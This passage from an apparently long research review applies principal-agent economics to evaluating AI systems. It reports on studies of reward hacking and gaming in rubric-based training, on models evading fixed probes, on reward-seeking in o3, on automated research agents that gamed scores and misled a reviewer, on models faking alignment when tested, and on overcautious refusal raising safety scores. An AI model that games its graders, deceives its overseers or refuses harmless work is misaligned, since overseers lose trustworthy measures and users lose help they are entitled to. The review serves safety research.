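| 2 | 1.60 | 0.40 | 3.79 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 1.23 | 0.31 | 3.88 | 3.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | – | 4.00 | 4.00 |

When λ is 0.5, evaluating one dimension makes the outcome worse than evaluating none. Each further evaluation raises the total value but reduces the effort spent on the dimensions still unevaluated. A developer who evaluates three of the four dimensions gets 97 per cent of the best possible value, but the fourth receives less than a third of its ideal effort. The high total would not be reassuring if the fourth dimension were whether the model deceives people.

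The first row also shows that Proposition 1 holds only when at least one dimension is evaluated. With no evaluation, only the developer's goals guide the agent, and it divides its effort perfectly. This assumes the agent already shares those goals, just as the case for a fixed wage assumes the teacher likes teaching. If λ is 1, the agent has no reason to do anything until the developer evaluates something, and every added evaluation helps.

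Wang and Huang say that when effort is equally productive on every dimension, dimensions with a higher index get more effort, but their proof also assumes that the true weights are equal. Suppose a developer values accuracy three times as much as formatting and evaluates only formatting, at its true weight. With λ at 0.5, formatting has an index of 1 and accuracy an index of 0.5, although the agent's weights are 1 for formatting and 1.5 for accuracy. The agent therefore puts 2.25 times as much effort into accuracy as into formatting, when the ideal is 9 times as much. Formatting's higher index here means only that its share of effort is larger than ideal.

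The agent puts too much effort into an evaluated dimension when its index is high relative to the others, and too little when it is relatively low. They also say that the threshold is an index of 1, which is incorrect. If the developer evaluates all four dimensions and doubles every reward weight, every index rises to 1.5, but the agent divides its effort as before. If the developer evaluates only one dimension and gives it half its true weight, its index is 0.75. That dimension still gets 1.71 units of effort instead of the ideal 1, because the other three each have an index of only 0.5.

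### Do tools outrun evaluation?

AI agents increasingly use tools, such as web browsers and databases. Wang and Huang argue that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and that many pairs of tools add another, such as whether the agent correctly uses one tool's output in the other. So the number of dimensions grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly, the share of dimensions evaluated shrinks towards zero.

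This part of the argument is sound if the assumptions about pairs and budgets hold. But Wang and Huang also conclude that reward hacking worsens without limit, which does not follow. Proposition 1 shows that incomplete evaluation distorts effort, but it does not show that less evaluation always distorts it more.

The next table extends the four-dimension example. Every pair of tools adds a dimension, all dimensions are equally valuable, and the developer evaluates five dimensions per tool. The last two columns show the value of the agent's work as a share of the best possible. In the first, the developer rewards each evaluated dimension at its true weight. In the second, the developer spreads the total true weight over the evaluated dimensions alone.

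| Tools | Dimensions | Evaluated | Value, fixed weight per evaluated dimension | Value, constant total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 500 | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 5,000 | 99.5% | 19.7% |

With fixed weights, the loss eventually shrinks, because the evaluation covers so little of the work that the agent mostly follows the goals it shares with the developer. If the total weight is held constant instead, the same reward is concentrated on an ever smaller share of the work, and the result is as bad as Wang and Huang expect. The second case seems closer to real training, since a reward does not become weaker just because it covers less of the work. But it is an extra assumption, and Wang and Huang offer no experiment to support it. They propose a test in which the same model is given more tools to see whether unevaluated quality falls.

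A developer might instead ask a single judge to score the whole piece of work. Wang and Huang object that one score is only one dimension and leaves the rest uncontrolled. In their own model, however, the agent already maximises a single total. A score that rose with every dimension in proportion to its true weight would leave nothing out, just as one measure can be enough in Budde's geometry. It is hard to find a judge that notices everything, especially over a long series of tool calls.

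Wang and Huang also suggest that a sufficiently capable agent would go from working around its evaluation to degrading it, for example by producing work that the evaluator cannot assess. Beyond that point, a more capable agent could leave the developer worse off. They present this as a conjecture.

### An agent without a wage

In most principal-agent models, the agent works for money. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, note that AI systems will probably receive no wage, though they think other resources, such as computing power, could replace wages in the models. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, observe that rewards for AI agents can be free and unlimited. For example, a developer can raise a reward from 1 to 100 without paying anyone more.

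Standard training aims for the highest average reward, so the developer, unlike an employer, does not have to weaken rewards to spare the agent risk. But the developer must still protect unmeasured work, and being able to raise rewards for free removes one of the pressures that keep human incentives moderate.

Remedies that rely on risk aversion, such as hiding which of two tasks will earn the higher rate, also fail without it. Surprise audits can still work, because a penalty for a failed audit lowers the average reward from cheating.

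The wage model fits the company that sells an AI service better than it fits the AI system. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen note that a provider may answer a request with a cheaper model than the customer wants, and the customer cannot see which model it used. They describe a contract that pays $0.03 for a long answer without checking it. Short answers go to a stronger model for comparison, and the provider earns $0.47 if the answer does well. In a calculation based on data from three OpenAI models, this contract gave the customer 14 per cent more value than the best simpler contract.

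In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) asks whether market prices could restrain an AI agent when its owner cannot write an incentive contract. The agent divides computing capacity between useful work and raising a proxy score, and cares about both the firm's profit and the score. When agents across the economy divert more capacity, wages fall and the remaining useful capacity becomes more profitable, which draws agents back to useful work. But diversion also makes an economy-wide loss more likely. That loss would reduce profits but not the score, so the restraint weakens. The restraint works only because the agent cares about profit, much as Wang and Huang's agent partly shares the developer's goals.

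### An agent that training changes

A bonus changes what a teacher finds worthwhile, but training changes the AI model itself, so λ may change, although Wang and Huang assume it is fixed. Good training may teach a model to be honest even when nobody is checking, while poor training may teach it to look for loopholes elsewhere. Bergemann and colleagues cite research in which training on simple forms of gaming led to more serious tampering with rewards.

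Training can also turn tasks into complements. A human agent has limited time, but a skill a model learns for one task may help it with many others. Wang and Huang accept that more effort on reasoning may improve both accuracy and coherence, so work on an evaluated dimension can improve an unevaluated one. This helps the developer, but not on dimensions that have little in common with the evaluated ones.

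Training searches more widely than a human agent does, which works against the developer. A teacher must think of a way to cheat, and the law or her conscience may stop her from using it. Training tries a vast number of answers and reinforces any that score well, including ones the developer never imagined. Bergemann and colleagues add that this can happen without any plan to deceive. Training removes only the misconduct that evaluators catch.

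Few economic models cover such surprises. Carlier and Davidson note that the vast majority assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. They found only two papers in which the principal was less rational than the agent.

### A principal that can rerun the agent

Unlike school and hospital regulators, AI developers can often calculate how strongly a reward model, an AI model that scores answers, responds to each aspect of an answer. This gives them the reward weights in Wang and Huang's index before they release the system. They still have to estimate the true weights by asking experts or users, so the calculation cannot reveal an aspect that nobody thought to list.

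AI developers can also train the same starting model twice, once with an added metric and once without. Researchers who studied the UK's GP pay scheme had no such comparison.

Finally, developers can keep some tests out of training. They can also restore a copy of a model from before a test, and that copy has no memory of it, whereas a hospital manager remembers last year's inspection. This makes held-out measures easier to protect for AI systems than in human institutions.

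The main limit is that an AI system may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Bergemann and colleagues assume that a system can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks. A high score on a test of ability is then strong evidence, while a low score may mean that the system held back, as Smith's school head might. Good behaviour is easier to fake, because a system can pass an alignment test by acting as its developers want only while they are watching. A high score on an alignment metric is therefore weaker evidence than an equally high score on a test of ability.

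## What happens when AI models are trained on many criteria at once?

Wang and Huang modeled a developer who scores some qualities of an answer and misses others, but they did not test the model on a real AI system. Several research teams came close in 2026 by training AI models on rubrics and then having judges that played no part in the training read the answers.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

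No program can check medical advice as it can check code, so developers write a rubric for each question, and an AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets. The reward is

R = [Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights, which describe things a good answer contains. The second covers criteria with negative weights, which describe faults, and adds to the reward when the answer avoids them. Dividing by the total size of the weights keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

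Suppose a user writes that her father's face is drooping and his speech is slurred, both signs of a stroke. The table shows how two answers score on an invented rubric.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her to call an ambulance now | 5 | Yes | No |
| Asks when the symptoms began | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains what causes a stroke | 3 | No | Yes |
| Lists risk factors | 3 | No | Yes |
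| Recommends a follow-up appointment | 2 | No | Yes |
| Recommends aspirin before a brain scan | −4 | No | No |
| Reward | | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Answer B scores higher, although it never tells her to call an ambulance. The rubric experiments described here all used GRPO, an algorithm that has the model write several answers to each question and then makes those that score above average more likely. If the model wrote only these two answers, training would push it towards B.

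A rubric is a multi-indicator scheme with fixed weights, like the points in the UK's GP pay scheme. Doctors could read the list of points, but a model in training usually sees only the question and learns from its scores what is rewarded. A GP practice earned nothing more once it passed the upper threshold for an indicator, while a model is rewarded for meeting a criterion in every answer.

### Training with a weak judge

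In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, scored the answers against rubrics in some runs, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B scored them in others. A panel of three more capable models from different companies then scored the same answers on the same rubrics.

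On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. When it erred, it was usually too generous, and training made answers that benefited from these errors more common. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel judges rejected. The share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. Two larger models showed the same rise in medicine.

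With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science. Results on HealthBench, an outside benchmark of medical conversations with physician-written criteria, were consistent with the panel's. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

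Mahmoud and colleagues sorted about 53,000 cases of false credit into three types of roughly equal size. The judge gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited a point that the answer only implied, or accepted something that was only on the same topic. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but in nearly the same proportions.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested how often judges give credit for criteria that an answer does not meet. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had marked as correct and used another model to delete the text that met the criterion, leaving the general statements around it. The judge GPT-4o-mini still gave 82 per cent of the credits it had given to the intact answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini still gave 70 per cent. In one example, the rubric required the model to ask where a patient lived. The model only said that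 guidelines differ between regions, and the judge gave it the point.

GPT-4o-mini's own scores kept rising to the end of training, even after the answers had stopped improving. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They gave the model the rubric and had it write answers, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two likelihoods, the more the model has absorbed the rubric's criteria. This measure closely tracked the panel's scores and peaked within 100 steps of them in every run. It can serve as a held-out check as long as nobody trains on it.

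### When the rubric itself is incomplete

A better judge cannot score qualities that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model. A panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when judging without it.

The judges also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02. AI judges that rate whole answers tend to favour longer ones, so their preference for the shorter originals is unlikely to be just a bias.

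The likely reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Mahmoud and colleagues used an AI model to classify 12,956 criteria and found that criteria of this kind carried 90.2 per cent of the weight. Only 8.6 per cent went to being correct or to leaving something out. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer far more easily than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the model went from meeting 27.6 per cent of the "include this" criteria to meeting 42.5 per cent, while its rate on the other criteria fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Its answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

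This resembles effort diversion, since the trained model did cover more of the listed points. But the added coverage also reduced accuracy directly, rather than just drawing effort away from it, because each added claim was another chance to be wrong.

The damage was smaller in science, where overall quality fell by 0.31 with the strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on the cause is correlational and that they trained each configuration only once. Their panel agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other, but it could still miss the same problems as the judges it was checking.

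### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to how the scores are added up. Under a weighted sum, a model can make up for missing the decision that matters by collecting easy points, as answer B did. The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it. In the stroke example, a developer could put the ambulance, the time of onset and the aspirin in one group with a weight of 12, and the three background items in another with a weight of 8. Answer A would still score 0.60, but answer B would drop to 0.40.

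The researchers trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and scored their medical answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria, such as stating an emergency referral clearly, that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training. The table shows the smaller model's results, averaged over three training runs.

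| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with the length limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped without rewording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

The usual method of training on many criteria raised coverage by 5.5 points but halved appropriateness. When a parent asked about a baby with a fever, the model trained this way wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the referral in text. Shortening the answers barely helped. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness.

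ProRubric also rewrites each group and adds a failure clause, which names a fault that cancels the group's credit. When the researchers added an unneeded, risky test to the original model's answers, the ordinary reward barely changed, while ProRubric's fell by 5.8 points. Even so, more than 60 per cent of the loss in appropriateness remained under ProRubric. The groups' scores are still added together, so extra material can still raise the reward. The trained model's answers ran to 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the original's. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could still apply, because grouping alone cannot penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

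Partial credit for each group did about as well as all-or-nothing marking. So did a single score for the whole checklist, which Wang and Huang had thought would leave most of the work uncontrolled. In all these versions, no criterion earns points by itself. The key targets in the NHS star ratings worked in a similar way.

Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing, for reasons the researchers could not explain. An AI model scored all of these answers, so the medical results do not show how patients would fare.

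### Dropping criteria at random

Another remedy is to vary the criteria between training steps. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step. Within a step, all answers to the same question were scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stayed comparable. GPT-4o-mini was the judge during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much scored answers to a separate set of medical and science questions.

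The table gives the stronger judge's scores as percentages, averaged over steps 400 to 600. The last column shows the highest score the model without dropout reached at any point.

| Model size and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped | Best without dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 8 billion, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
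| 4 billion, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
| 4 billion, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7 billion, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 1.7 billion, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropout slowed the decline late in training in every row, at one or both rates, but didn't stop it. It barely lowered scores on the full training rubric. Stopping training at the peak would have beaten the later results with dropout in every row, so a developer who can occasionally run a stronger judge as a held-out measure would have gained more by stopping then. Choosing the stopping point by its score does slightly inflate that score. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when the peak has passed.

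Dropout, which randomly leaves criteria out of the reward, resembles the hidden weights that Ederer and colleagues studied. Those weights balance effort only if the agent is risk-averse, and GRPO has no built-in risk aversion. Yang and colleagues show that, on average, dropout only rescales the advantage one answer has over another. They suggest, but have not established, that it works by making some advantages noisier, which slows learning from them. Suppose one answer beats its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of being dropped, both answers lead by 2 points on average, but the first lead has a standard deviation of 2 and the second a standard deviation of 1. If they are right, a trick that satisfies one criterion would spread more slowly than a broad improvement.

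Some of their other tests fit this explanation. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered everything that mattered. Giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most scored 27.0 on the medical benchmark, compared with 28.2 for the model with no remedy. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them one by one. If two criteria are nearly the same, independent dropout at 50 per cent removes both only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the same trick is still rewarded. Overlap between citation measures likewise let Italian researchers raise several of them with one tactic.

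### Fixed and updated measures

Fan and Yoon revised the rubric after each stage of training, using the model's recent answers to find loose wording, whereas dropout leaves the wording unchanged. Their judge also had to confirm that an answer contained the required content and supported it. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical questions, was 6 to 20 points higher than with a fixed judge, depending on the model. They changed several things at once, including adding a separate quiz on the facts in each answer, so it is unclear from this gain how much the revisions contributed.

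Experiments with *probes* give a cleaner comparison of fixed and updated measures. Probes are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input instead of its text. Researchers fit a probe to examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and then use it to estimate which kind the model is producing. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports experiments that used probe scores as the training signal, with a separate penalty to preserve the model's other abilities.

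The researchers started with models that complied with harmful requests and trained them until the probes no longer detected harmfulness. With fixed probes, the models learned to pass while still complying, whether they had to satisfy one probe or 16 at once. When the researchers refitted the probes after each model update, harmful compliance fell substantially. They reused the same labelled examples throughout, so the definition of harm stayed the same while the probes followed changes in how the model represented it.

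They also trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, for honesty with updated probes and tested it on 100 prompts that press a model to contradict its beliefs. Its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one simple probe per layer, and to as much as 0.75 with several, with no loss of general ability. These gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose which version of each model to report by its score on the same test.

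Probes fitted from scratch to the trained models detected dishonesty and harmfulness almost as well as before. A developer could therefore use a fresh probe as a held-out measure. The researchers do not settle whether fresh probes would work as well after stronger training.

The probes had the opposite weakness to the medical rubrics. They penalised harm but did not describe a good answer, and the models satisfied them in odd ways. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas and called it a "bomb dish". Explicit refusals made up at most 1 per cent of the chosen models' answers to harmful prompts, and many answers were garbled. The model trained for honesty stayed coherent.

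### Does varied training teach a model to please its grader?

Even if training on many tasks and graders makes narrow tricks useless, a model could learn a more general one, which is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Researchers call this *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that aims to do the job properly behave alike whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

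In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader or OpenAI's leaders by changing what it believed each wanted. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other read the reverse. Any difference in the copies' behaviour shows whose wishes the model follows.

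They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one training run, before any safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish the job only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. In Wang and Huang's terms, the alignment gap grew during training.

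The pattern also appeared in choices with no right answer, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Over the run, o3 increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and an invented EU law. Its choices among the users, the leaders and the law changed much less. The strength of the trend varied between tasks, and Højmark and colleagues could not rule out that something in the documents favoured one side.

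The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 was trained differently from the original model, so reward-seeking may depend on the amount or type of training, but one failed replication isn't enough to tell which.

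There is a theoretical reason to expect varied training to favour general habits. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 1,000 practice attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be rewarded in 100 attempts if there are ten kinds, but in only one attempt if there are 1,000. A habit that works everywhere can be rewarded in all 1,000 attempts in both cases. Højmark and colleagues expect continued training to make models rely more on tracking the grader, because doing so scores well on many kinds of task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij wrote with colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a formal account of why some traits spread during training. Researchers could use its measurements to test arguments like this one, which are mostly qualitative so far.

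Doing what the user wants is also a general habit, and varied training should favour it for the same reason. When the grader is right, doing what the user wants and satisfying the grader earn the same reward, so training on more such tasks cannot favour one over the other. When the grader is wrong, satisfying it earns more. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, a model that ignored the rubric and wrote short, accurate answers would have earned less reward than one that covered every point in the rubric.

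## What happens when an automated researcher optimises several alignment benchmarks?

People chose the training method in the rubric experiments, but in two 2026 studies from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, AI agents invented training methods, tried them on smaller models and kept the ones that scored best. The agents were in much the same position as the teacher paid for test scores. They had one score to raise in the April study, and several benchmarks, or standard tests, for each of ten alignment failures in the August study.

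### A single score in April

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements, a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The models' task was to pick the better of two chat replies. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have after training on the correct answers. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

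The agents also tried to game the score. Some found patterns in the data that revealed the right answers without the weak teacher's help. Others repeated a method many times and kept the luckiest result, or used the scoring system itself to work out some of the answers. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the researchers detected and disqualified these entries.

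The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, two tasks the agents had not used to develop it. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system, and gained half a point, which could have been chance. They tested only one idea, with a simple way of reading the model's preferences, so this is weak evidence that the methods fail on production models. They advised future researchers to let agents optimise on several datasets and then test the resulting methods on new ones.

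### Ten failures with several benchmarks each

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) followed much of that advice. It assigned a team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to each of ten alignment failures. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method and wrote the code. Another AI model checked the code against the rules, which banned using benchmark data or answers from stronger models. The agent then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, received its scores and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers and never saw the test questions, which closed some of the loopholes from April.

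Each failure had three to five benchmarks from different sources. For jailbreaks, which are disguised requests for harmful help, they covered three kinds of disguise. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. For three benchmarks, that is the cube root of the product of the three shares. The table compares this score with an ordinary average for three invented methods.

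| Method | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 10% | 57% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Method A ranks first by the ordinary average but last by the geometric mean, because it does nothing for the third benchmark and anything multiplied by zero is zero. A method that made the model worse on any benchmark also scored zero. Agents therefore gained most by working on their weakest benchmark. If method B improved from 10 to 20 per cent on benchmark 3, its score would rise from 40 to 50 per cent, whereas the same ten points on benchmark 1 would raise it only to 42.

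This is closer to the employer's profit in Fehr and Schmidt's experiment than to the weighted sums in most rubric training. Unlike in the experiment, the agents' own score here depends on every benchmark.

A respectable overall score can still obscure a low score on one benchmark. The best method for sycophancy closed 68 per cent of the gap on one benchmark and 33 per cent on another. Its overall score of 26 per cent implies that it closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third.

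### Three checks outside the score

The researchers first checked that the training had not damaged the model's general abilities. They tested each model on college-level knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, and rejected a method if its model scored below the untrained model on any of these by more than sampling error could explain.

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, which the operating system prevented the agents from reading. It had to test the same problem in a different setting. Lying under pressure and lying because a user said to, for example, are different problems, so the researchers would not use a benchmark for one to test a fix for the other.

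The last check was Petri, an open-source auditing tool. An AI auditor invents a new scenario, talks to the model for one, three or five turns and tries to provoke the bad behaviour. An AI judge then rates the model's worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. For each failure, the researchers audited whichever of the leading methods had the best held-out result. Because they had used the held-out benchmark to choose, the audit was the only test in the main experiment that had not been used to select methods.

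### What the agents achieved

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% | Text adventures that set reward against ethics |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when pressed | 82% | New situations that give a reason to deceive |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | Tasks that use software tools |
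| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% | A new family of jailbreaks |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | Two-person stories and new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 57% | A different privacy law, from one of the same benchmarks |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | Other games from one of the same benchmarks |
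| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 40% | Checking summaries against their sources |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | New questions with repeated pushback |

For every failure, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. The methods chosen for the audit also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they beat the untrained model in the audit for almost every failure and conversation length. The percentages in the table are probably a little too high, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. The held-out tests for privacy and power seeking are also less demanding, because they came from a benchmark that the agents had partly optimised.

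Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. However, the researchers could not test and revise their proposals, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison.

The capability check used only 200 or 300 questions per test, so a method could lose roughly 11 points before the researchers rejected it. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. Any one of these falls could be chance, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand tries. The check worked as a threshold, and the agents earned nothing for staying well above it.

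### Cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts

After the runs, an AI monitor read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and a second model reviewed the suspicious ones in full. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. Some agents did more than one of these.

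Only one of the 39 methods ranked in the top three for the failure it targeted. It was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, and the researchers did not report it as their result for any failure.

The rate counts only the cheating that the monitor caught, so it is a minimum. In its summary of the August study, Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning. The company warns that later models may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

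### One benchmark against several

Chen and colleagues tested whether using several benchmarks mattered by having one team optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark, then scoring the winning method on the whole set.

| Benchmark | Did the agents optimise it? | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | Yes | 70.9% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | No | −11.9% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | No | 2.0% |
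| InjecAgent | No | 69.4% |

The method barely helped on one unseen benchmark and made results worse on another. Chen and colleagues concluded that it had learned the surface features of one benchmark rather than how to resist prompt injection in general. Yet it did almost as well on InjecAgent, the held-out benchmark from the main experiment, as on the benchmark the agents had optimised. A developer who optimised one benchmark and checked the result only on InjecAgent would have thought the method worked generally. A single held-out measure can therefore miss the same gaps as the measure it is meant to check.

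A larger test on jailbreaks used three teams of eight agents and scored each team on a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69, 24 or 79 per cent of the gap on its own benchmark, depending on the team. When the researchers gave each team's winner three other tests, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues explain in the web version of the report that one of these three tests measured whether the model still answered harmless questions. Nobody would expect a better defence against jailbreaks to raise that score, so the average understates how far the methods carried over to other jailbreaks.

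Chen and colleagues advise agents to optimise as many benchmarks as possible by default. Their results support using several benchmarks instead of one, but the researchers did not compare two with three or five, so the results do not show how many are enough. The choice of benchmarks may matter as much as the number.

### Does improving every benchmark require a real change?

Chen and colleagues argue that improving scores on all the benchmarks for a failure "requires a genuine change in the model's behavior". The failure of the single-benchmark methods supports this, as do the audits, which share no scenarios with the benchmarks. But the change may not be the one the developer wanted.

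The clearest example comes from an extra experiment in which agents worked on ten safety problems at once, including deception, self-harm and misinformation. Twelve agents spent a week on GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and another twelve on the larger Qwen2.5-72B. This time the agents optimised the Petri audit itself. An ordinary geometric mean would have been too strict, because the untrained models were already close to safe on most problems and one unchanged result would have cancelled all the gains. The researchers therefore used

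score = (problems improved / 10) × geometric mean over the improved problems

A method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on one problem and left nine alone would score only 8 per cent.

The best accepted method for GLM-4-32B scored 21.6 per cent. Another scored 48.0 per cent and beat it on nine of the ten problems, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Of the 73 methods rejected for this model, 69 failed for that reason, as did 84 of the 90 rejected for the larger model. Refusing more was a real change in behaviour, and it raised almost every safety score, much as a few extra references could help an Italian researcher meet two thresholds. More safety scores of the same kind would not have exposed the problem. The researchers caught it because they had foreseen it and added a measure that falls when the model refuses more.

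Even the accepted winner refused slightly more often than the untrained model, and the increase was only just within the allowed margin of error. The search ended close to the limit, like the ambulance services that aimed for 75 per cent and no further.

Reducing one of the ten problems conflicted less with reducing the others than with keeping the model helpful. Nine of the ten best accepted methods for GLM-4-32B reduced all ten problems. Giving harmful help was the problem that got worse most often, under 135 of 340 methods, but usually by too little to distinguish from chance.

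### Higher scores without safer audits

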